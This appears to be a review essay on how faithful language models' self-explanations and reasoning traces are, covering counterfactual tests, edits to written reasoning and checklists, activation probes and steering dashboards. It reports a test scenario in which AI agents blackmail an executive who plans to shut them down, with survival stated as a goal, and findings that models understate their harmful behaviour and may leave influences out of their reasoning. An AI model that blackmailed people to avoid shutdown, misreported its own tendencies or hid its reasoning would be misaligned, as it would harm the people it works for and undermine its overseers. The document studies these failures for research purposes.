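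The claim about access seems too strong. The model writes E with the same parameters it used to write O, and its attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some of what went into O may therefore be available when the model writes E, though the model may not use it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on models predicting their own behaviour and concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models. It attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, and adds that the experiments do not demonstrate any explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

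Sarkar also accepts LIME's output as a real explanation, because LIME computes it from the model's behaviour. But LIME's linear model can be badly wrong about the classifier, so the origin of a statement doesn't settle whether it is true. A self-generated counterfactual makes a definite prediction that anyone who can run the model can check. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats explanations as claims about behaviour that researchers can test by editing the prompt and running the model again. Even if Sarkar is right about the mechanism, the predictions could still be reliable.

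An early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

### Counterfactuals against a known decision boundary

A stated change is easy to test, but it is much harder to check whether a smaller one would also have worked, because free text allows too many possible edits to try. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem with three small prediction tasks in which they could list every possible case. The income task has 1,920 possible people, who differ in age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels), and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. The house-price task has 1,600 possible houses and a threshold of $1.5 million. The heart disease task has 1,936 possible patients, who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

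The researchers described every case in words and asked the model for a prediction on each. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, so they could look up the nearest case with the other answer. They then asked the model to revise each case so that the model would give the other answer.

A counterfactual is valid if the model does give the other answer when it receives the revised case in a new conversation. Validity is the share of cases with a valid counterfactual. For the valid ones, the researchers also measured how far the model overshot:

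excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's counterfactual and x* is the nearest case that changes the answer. The function d is Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose the model's counterfactual makes a person 20 years older and leaves their education unchanged, when making them 4 years older would have been enough. Ages span 79 years and there are two features, so the excess distance is (16/79)/2, or about 0.10.

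The seven models included Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, the answers were usually valid but far beyond the boundary. All of o3's answers were valid, but on average they overshot by 0.16 of the data's span on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any system that expects bigger houses to cost more would change its prediction for that house, so a reader learns very little about o3 from that answer.

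When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change and defined how to measure it, the answers usually fell short of the boundary. Average validity on the income task dropped from 97% to 36%, and o3's validity dropped to around 40%. The valid answers were now very close to the boundary, but a user has no way to tell which answers are valid without running the model. The results for o3 show the change:

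| Task | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exactly the nearest, any change | Exactly the nearest, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task. Excess distance covers only valid answers, so it doesn't show how far the invalid ones fell short.

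Suggesting too small a change is the more dangerous mistake. A clinician might prescribe a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure to the figure in the model's reply, and the model would still rate the patient as high risk.

### Why the models miss

Neither the distance measure nor the prompt wording explains the result. Mayne and colleagues tried three other distance measures with Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. Under each, Llama's counterfactuals were valid 100% of the time when it was asked for any change and about 12% or 13% of the time when it was asked for the smallest change, compared with 15% under Gower's distance. They also had o3 write twenty versions of each prompt, and none led Llama to give counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal.

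Randomness is a more serious worry, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this and not treat a single run as definitive. If the decision boundary moved a lot between runs, it would be unreasonable to expect the model to locate it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues ran Llama on fifty rewordings of the income task, with random sampling switched on. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all fifty versions. This is good evidence that randomness does not explain most of Llama's invalid counterfactuals, but they did not repeat the check on the other six models.

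The stronger models could also do the necessary arithmetic. When asked to pick the nearest of four houses by Gower's distance, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek reasoning models at least 98% of the time. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%.

Language models seem to produce counterfactuals without predicting their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while producing counterfactuals. The samples contained comparisons of candidate houses and correct distance calculations, but they often referred to the boundary of some external model, and none addressed whether a candidate would change DeepSeek's own answer. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance rose too.

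They suggest that this is unsurprising because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Some researchers now train models on that task, as in the work of Karvonen and colleagues and in *Introspective Coupling* (2026).

A simpler remedy is to let the model run the altered case. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances. Its solution is to give the model access to its own API, the interface through which software sends it prompts, so that it can submit the altered case and report the result. This seems clearly better for a "what if" control, since the user gets the model's actual output for the altered case rather than its guess about that output.

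### Harder targets

With only two possible answers, a large enough change will usually produce the other one, but validity is much lower when the target is a particular number. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. In one school maths problem, someone fills a box with sweets and brownies until it weighs 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When they gave it the revised problem, it answered 26.

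Validity with the plain prompt ranged from 0% to 13% on such maths problems. Six of the seven models reached at least 84% on film review sentiment.

The same experiments show that asking a follow-up question in the same chat is a poor test of a counterfactual, because it can easily give a false confirmation. When the models answered the revised problem in the original conversation, where the target number was still visible, validity on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small and from 6% to 85% for the larger Gemma model. Seeing the target number probably influenced their answers. On some other tasks, keeping the original conversation lowered validity.

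### Larger models and more human-looking edits

Evidence on model size is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to give valid counterfactuals more often, but their main results mostly show the opposite. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. With the plain prompt, the larger model gave valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons.

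Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a much stronger trend with model size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on judging film reviews and deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each model made a small edit meant to reverse its own answer about a text, then classified the edited text. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that reversed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded about 4% of the time and the largest 89%.

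This doesn't show that large models can locate their decision boundaries. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would also have changed the model's answer. Much of the improvement could also come from large models being better at the task. In their example, a review calling a film "dull" and "predictable" becomes one calling it "engaging" and "enjoyable". Any competent classifier would change its answer, so a model can succeed by using general information about what positive reviews look like, without any information about itself.

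They also compared the models' edits with words that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. Larger models placed more of their edits on those words. One version of the prompt asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. It gave the highest overlap with human evidence and the smallest edits, each in 15 of 20 settings, but it did not reliably make the edits work. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, overlap rose from 43% to 60% while the success rate fell from 92% to 82%, so a developer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the prompt whose edits worked less often. The success rate fell on both tasks for all three of the largest Qwen models.

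### What newer models changed

The models in these tests are now old, and more recent ones give explanations that carry some real information about their behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question about, say, a patient and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar cases came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

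gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 25%, because the rise closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacks.

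They also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although someone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

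Increasing model size didn't solve this problem. Gains grew with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. These experiments also didn't repeat the harder test from 2025, which asked for the smallest change that would alter an answer.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are more pessimistic about self-knowledge. They asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations, then measured what the models did. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models showed no detectable advantage specific to predicting themselves. Asking models about themselves also led them to understate harmful behaviour, compared with asking the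 same questions about a generic agent.

These two findings may be compatible, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts of general tendencies, while the 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues used explanations of particular decisions. A model could give an informative explanation of a decision it has just made and still be poor at forecasting its behaviour across many situations, and someone using a "what if" control often needs that forecast.

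### Whether the explanations help people

The predictors in those experiments were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 human volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and had to predict its answer to a related question. They had no explanation in the first phase. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, either its chain-of-thought or a justification written after the answer.

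The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Random guessing would score about 50%. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a volunteer who had guessed correctly switched to the wrong answer after reading a convincing but irrelevant detail. A tool meant to help people oversee a model should not make them much more confident when it barely improves their accuracy.

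Hong and Roth report much larger improvements for language models acting as judges, averaging about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations using follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote. With the explanations, GPT-3.5 guessed on 91% of the questions, up from 57%, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. Most of the apparent improvement came from guessing more often, and GPT-3.5 might have got many of the additional questions right without the explanations if it had been forced to choose.

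### A stated step that the model may not have taken

A model's account of its answer can also name an intermediate step, and a user might want to change the answer by changing that step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

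The researchers then traced how the model computed the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get something near 92. The other computed the last digit, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, and neither involved carrying a 1.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Sarkar's argument fits this case well.

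The explanation would still pass a test that changed only the inputs. For 37 + 59, the school method and the two paths both give 96. But the explanation fails as a description of the intermediate steps. Suppose a tool displayed "carry: 1" and let the user change it to 0. Under the school method, the answer would fall to 86. If the tracing is right, the model has no carry to change, so the control would have no effect on the answer.

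The tracing is also limited because Lindsey and colleagues did it on a replacement model, a copy of Claude in which interpretable parts stand in for some of the original ones. They describe this copy as incomplete and imperfect, and they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The absence of a carry is therefore less certain than the paths they found, because a carry could be in a part of the computation that the copy leaves out. They can test a path by changing it in Claude itself, but they can't test a carry this way unless they find one. When Claude was predicting the year of a journal article, they replaced the component for "6 + 9" with one for "9 + 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

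## Editing a model's written reasoning or checklist

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. A tool can let a person edit one of these steps, such as an entry in a marking rubric or a line of working, and then have the model continue from the edited text. These steps come before the answer, unlike Claude's description of carrying a 1, which it gave after its sum. A language model generates each new word from all the preceding text, so the edit changes the model's input.

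When someone edits a step in the model's written reasoning, the system itself produces the new response, without a surrogate. But the original question is still in the prompt, so the model may answer directly from it, regardless of what is written in the step. Editing the step works as a control only if the step is a mediator, meaning that the model's answer depends on it.

### Checklists that imply one answer

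Developers often ask a model to fill in a fixed structure before it decides, partly so that an expert can correct the structure. A doctor might change an item on a diagnostic checklist and expect the diagnosis to change with it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions change correctly after such edits. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns the structure into a decision, so that every edit implies exactly one correct new decision.

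| Benchmark | What the model writes first | The edit | The decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A true-or-false rubric for a student's chemistry answer | Flip entries | A grade, equal to the number of true entries | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | Flip answers | Whether the claim is supported or refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | Swap columns or operators | Whether the statement is true | 1,252 |
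| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short program runs | Change a value | The program's output | 788 |

In one chemistry case, a student explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen3 8B marked seven of the eight rubric entries true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, placed the edited rubric at the start of the model's reply and let the model fill in the grade. It wrote 6, as the grading rule requires.

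The code tasks work the same way. For example, a program might add 1 to its input to get y, then double y. For an input of 3, the trace lists y as 4 and the output as 8. If someone changes y to 7 in the trace, the output should be 14. A model that ignores the trace and works through the program again will still answer 8.

Write m for the structure the model produced, y for its decision, m* for the edited structure and y* for the decision after the edit. The researchers report two scores:

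consistency before the edit = the share of cases where C(m) = y

consistency before and after = the share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

The difference between the scores is the share of cases in which the model's decision matched its own structure but not the edited one. The score before the edit is a kind of factual agreement, so a model can score well without using its checklist. If it reaches the right decision directly from the question, that decision will still match a correct checklist.

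### How often the decision follows the edit

The twelve models had between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families. Somov and colleagues found that the score dropped by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average on three of the four benchmarks. The drop on TabFact was only about 7 points, but there the models' decisions seldom matched their own queries in the first place. These are the results for four of the models, with the score before the edit followed by the score before and after:

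| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B | 76% → 55% | 87% → 76% | 22% → 15% | 46% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% → 64% | 81% → 59% | 47% → 35% | 60% → 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% → 75% | 85% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 66% → 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% → 70% | 45% → 10% | 66% → 56% | 74% → 16% |

The largest drop was on code, for the largest model, Qwen3 235B. Its output matched its own trace 74% of the time, but in most of those cases the output no longer matched after someone changed a value. Within the Qwen family, the drop on code grew from 13 points for the smallest model to 58 for the largest.

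This is probably because a capable model can run a short program without the trace. The chemistry grade is different because it is a count of the true entries, so the model needs the rubric to work it out. On that benchmark, the strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points. Fact-checking is more like the code tasks. The models gave the right verdict 82% of the time on average without a checklist and only 59% with one, so they didn't need it much.

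If this explanation is right, editing a model's working will have the least effect on the tasks the model does best. That would be a problem for current frontier models, which are far better at code than the models tested, but the experiments don't test this prediction. The researchers also switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so the results provide little evidence about models that reason at length before filling in a checklist.

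The researchers corrected a model's structure when it was wrong and put an error in it when it was right. Models generally followed the errors more often than the corrections, although the rates were close on AVeriTeC. This is a drawback for the tools developers have in mind, because an expert would mostly edit the structure to correct mistakes.

This result also counts against a charitable explanation of the drops, that a model may disregard an edit because it detects that the edit is false and uses the correct information instead. If so, the model should follow corrections more readily than errors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because corrections apply only to cases the model had already got wrong, which are probably harder.

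### Instructions, tools and training

The models had no warning that their work might be edited, so Somov and colleagues also tested prompts that gave one. One prompt said that the structure might have changed and that the model should trust it over the original question. A stronger version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The researchers conclude that stronger prompts bring limited and inconsistent gains, which holds for the two 8-billion-parameter models they discuss. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

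The full results are more favorable to prompting. On fact-checking, the strongest prompt raised Qwen3 32B from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. It made little difference on code. For Qwen3 235B on fact-checking, both consistency and accuracy fell almost to zero. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the software probably couldn't read the model's answers. The same fault may explain some of this model's low score under the ordinary prompt.

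Having a tool do the last step worked much better. The model still fills in the structure, but then passes it to a small program that applies the rule and returns the decision. For a rubric, the model only has to copy out a list of trues and falses. Across the eight models tested, the drop after an edit was mostly below 3 points. Gemma 2 2B and Falcon 3 3B, two of the smallest models, still had trouble copying the chemistry rubric correctly and dropped 26 and 18 points. On fact-checking, no model dropped more than 3 points with the tool. The paper gives both 41 and 63 points for Qwen3 8B's drop on that benchmark without the tool, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

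The researchers infer that much of the original failure came from difficulty applying the rule, not from models bypassing the structure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and prevents it from substituting its own answer. For code, the researchers themselves favour bypassing as the explanation, since the large Qwen models could clearly run the programs yet improved the most.

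The tool also lowered average accuracy, from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 40% to 30% on code and from 59% to 50% on fact-checking. One plausible reason is that a model can ignore its own faulty checklist and still get the answer right, whereas a program that applies the rule to the checklist can't. A developer who makes the decision follow edits to the checklist therefore also makes it depend on every mistake in the checklist.

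The last remedy was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. Here the favoured reply followed the edited structure, while the other kept the old decision. The training raised Qwen3 8B's score before and after the edit from 52% to 73% on chemistry grading and from 30% to 37% on code.

On fact-checking, the same training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its consistency before the edit from 72% to 93%, but the score that includes the edit went from 31% to 29%. A developer who looked only at the first two measures would miss that the model had become no better at following an edited checklist.

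### Editing free-form reasoning

Most chain-of-thought is ordinary prose, with no fixed rule for how an edit should affect the answer. Early tests therefore checked only whether the answer changed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off partway and asked for an answer, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

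In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. In this case the model clearly used the edited step, even though the figure in the question was still 24%.

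How much the reasoning mattered depended heavily on the task. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, much as the larger Qwen models later did on code.

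### Editing the text or the activations

A changed answer is better evidence if the experimenter predicted what it would change to. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) describes a task that allows such a prediction. The prompt lists facts about made-up words, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of these facts, writing down each step.

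Suppose a prompt includes these facts: the dax of Mip is Lorn, the fep of Lorn is Grun, and the fep of Tavik is Besh. When asked for the fep of the dax of Mip, the model writes "Lorn" as its first step and then answers "Grun". If the first step were "Tavik", the answer should be "Besh".

The researchers made this change in two ways:

- In a text edit, they replaced "Lorn" with "Tavik" in the model's writing, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.
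- In an interchange intervention, they left "Lorn" in the text but replaced the activations at that position, in one layer, with those from a run in which the model had written "Tavik".

Either change counted as a success only if the answer became "Besh". This flip-to-target criterion is stricter than counting any change in the answer, because a swap that only damages the computation can also change the answer.

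For Qwen3 4B, editing the text of a written step produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and swapping the step's activations (an interchange intervention) did so 76.9% of the time. Copying the same activations to a random position did so only 11.3% of the time, so the effect depends on the particular step. Swapping the activations of the relevant fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, which the researchers treat as the most a swap can achieve. By that standard, the written steps carried most of the information the model used.

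Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's answer depends on its stated steps. On matched cases, 111 answers flipped only under the text edit and 14 only under the swap. The difference was largest on the easiest items, at 20 points for two-step chains compared with 7 for six-step chains.

The swap's limits may explain some of this difference. Even changing the underlying fact failed 17% of the time, and the word "Lorn" stays in the text, where the network's earliest layers can still process it. A "what if" control edits the text, so its success rate is 88.2%. The swap is better evidence about the original answer, because it tests whether the model was using the step before anyone edited the text.

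The smaller Qwen3 1.7B's success rate under the swap fell from 68% with two steps to 30% with six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Here the larger model relied more on its written steps, the opposite of the result on code. A more capable model may be better both at using its written steps and at working without them, so how much it relies on them would depend on the task. Many models can work out the result of a three-line program without writing out the steps, but few could follow six made-up facts that way. This explanation is tentative because both models are small and the task is artificial.

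### When the model settles on an answer early

An edit to a late step is unlikely to matter if the model has already settled on its answer. To check whether models settle early, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from partway through their reasoning. They used a probe on the activations, and also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. They used a separate language model, the monitor, to identify which answer, if any, the text so far indicated.

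On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together.

The researchers summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations come to contain it. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

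Two of their examples show what this could mean for someone editing the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2, then switched after the sentence about a difference in Python 3. Changing that sentence might well alter the answer, while changing a sentence in the first example probably wouldn't. The researchers didn't make these edits, so this is a guess.

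Signs of hesitation in the text were less common in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations appeared in 2.0% of steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in DeepSeek-R1's ordinary MMLU responses.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited steps of this kind in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They studied nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing but the model was still writing what looked like reasoning.

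Replacing the text of the inactive steps changed the accuracy of the final answer by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy more. A user who edited an inactive step would usually see no change in the answer, and would have had little warning of this. Three language models that read only the text agreed with one another on the type of mismatch, but they mostly chose a different type from the one the activations indicated.

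The 61.9% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a solution that states its answer in the last line counts as mismatched whenever the activations reach that answer a few steps sooner, even if the earlier steps were essential. The replacement test is more useful here because it measures the effect of the text directly.

### What an unchanged answer means

Some tests score a model's reasoning as unfaithful if editing it leaves the answer unchanged. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one that replaces the whole chain-of-thought with three dots. An unchanged answer shows that the model can reach it without the text, but the model may still have used the text when it was there.

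Editing a step may leave the answer unchanged because the step was redundant. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as necessary if replacing it, and regenerating everything after it, leads to a wrong answer. The paper estimates this by generating several continuations from the altered step and counting how many fail. Removing the unnecessary steps from a large Qwen model's solutions to school maths problems cut the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. So changing most steps in an ordinary solution may have little effect on the answer even if the model reads every one of them, because it can recover the same information from another step or from the question.

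The model may also detect the edit and correct it. If someone changes 24% to 20% in the working but the question still says 24%, the model might point out the mismatch and go back to 24%. The answer would then stay the same because the model had checked the step against the question. This is useful for a student checking arithmetic, but in a test of the control it would look as if the model had ignored the edited step.

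The model's text after the edit can help distinguish these cases. If the model restores the old value or remarks on the contradiction, that is evidence of repair. This check isn't possible in the checklist experiments of Somov and colleagues, because the model had to give its decision immediately after the edited structure.

Repair makes it hard to measure how much a step matters, because the model may bring back whatever the experimenter removes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a test scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, then generated 100 new continuations from each sentence.

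When the researchers removed a sentence from the model's reasoning, the same idea often came back a few lines later. They kept removing it until it stayed away, and measured the idea's "resilience" by the number of rounds this took. Then they compared the model's decisions with the idea present and with it entirely absent.

After a single removal, every type of sentence seemed to matter about equally. But when the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, and declarations such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect. The declarations were also the easiest to remove, usually disappearing within four rounds. Someone reading the reasoning might easily have taken survival as the motive and edited that sentence. The decision would have stayed the same, and in this case the reader would have been right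 to conclude that the sentence hardly mattered. Macar and colleagues caution that this isn't definitive evidence about what was happening inside the models.

### Hand edits and the model's own alternatives

The same experiments show that the source of an edit can matter as much as its meaning. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested another approach. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model at a different point. The alternative was resampling, in which the model generates many next sentences at the chosen point and the researchers pick one with the meaning they want.

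Inserting handwritten or borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the models used blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Just after the insertion, the model continued as if nothing had been added for 24.5% of handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

A resampled sentence is one the model could have written at that point, so it fits what came before. A handwritten sentence can be very unlikely in its context, and the model may treat it as a mistake and move on. In one example, the model was considering the security director's email about a passcode when the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went straight on to discuss the keycard and the passcode.

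Wording may also explain part of the difference. The handwritten sentences were generic, while a resampled one, such as "However, that's speculative," might be a response to a specific idea the model had just raised. An equally specific handwritten objection might work better than the generic ones, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a sentence's relevance from the effect of whether a person or the model wrote it.

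The pattern also depends on the subject. On maths problems, the model ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than objections to a strategy do. That fits the television example, where changing a percentage directly changed the answer.

Hand edits can therefore mislead about whether a model's reasoning matters. If a typed doubt has no effect, the model's own doubts might still have changed its decision. But typing into a "what if" control is also a hand edit, so the control can be expected to have the same low success rate. A tool could instead offer alternatives sampled from the model. This would give more dependable responses, but generating many continuations for each sentence takes a lot of compute. It would also limit users to steps the model might have written anyway, which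 rules out many of the corrections an expert would want to make.

### Influences missing from the text

A user can edit only what the model has written down, and some influences on the answer never appear there. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint had worked and, for each, chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue.

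The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at a particular sentence. The hint had slightly biased many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". An editor has no single false step to correct, although the reasoning as a whole still affects the answer.

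Training might make such omissions more common. Lanham and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences could pressure a model to disguise reasoning that the training discourages. When a language model paraphrased their own model's reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so they found no sign of information hidden in the wording. If a model did learn to leave such reasoning out, the sentences an editor most needed to change would be missing, and the behaviour might remain.

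## Adjusting a model's internal state through sliders and text descriptions

Some influences on an answer never appear in a language model's text, so several tools let users read and change its activations. TalkTuner, for example, is a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation that shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user set each one by hand.

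Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg led the project at Harvard. Weaver recounts in *Inside the Black Box* (2025) that the project began when Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then addressed her as a woman when she suggested a dress. She and Wattenberg wondered whether ChatGPT had an internal model of gender.

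### How TalkTuner reads and sets an attribute

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner on an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they used two language models to generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user who was, for example, an older adult or a man. When GPT-4 classified the users from the conversations, its labels matched the intended ones for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

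To read an attribute such as gender, the researchers used probes:

1. Add the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message, as though the chatbot had started to write them.
2. Save the activation at the last of these words, a list of 5,120 numbers at each layer.
3. Train a probe for each category. The probe gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum shows how likely the category is.

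On invented conversations held back from training, the best of these reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

To set an attribute, TalkTuner uses steering, which means adding a vector to the activations:

new activation = x + N·v

Here x is the original activation, v is a direction taken from a probe's weights, and N is the strength. In their tests, Chen and colleagues used a strength of 8 in layers 20 to 29 and repeated the addition until the reply was complete. If a user sets gender to male, the chatbot rewrites its reply and the dashboard shows 100% confidence, which describes the user's setting and isn't a measurement of the model.

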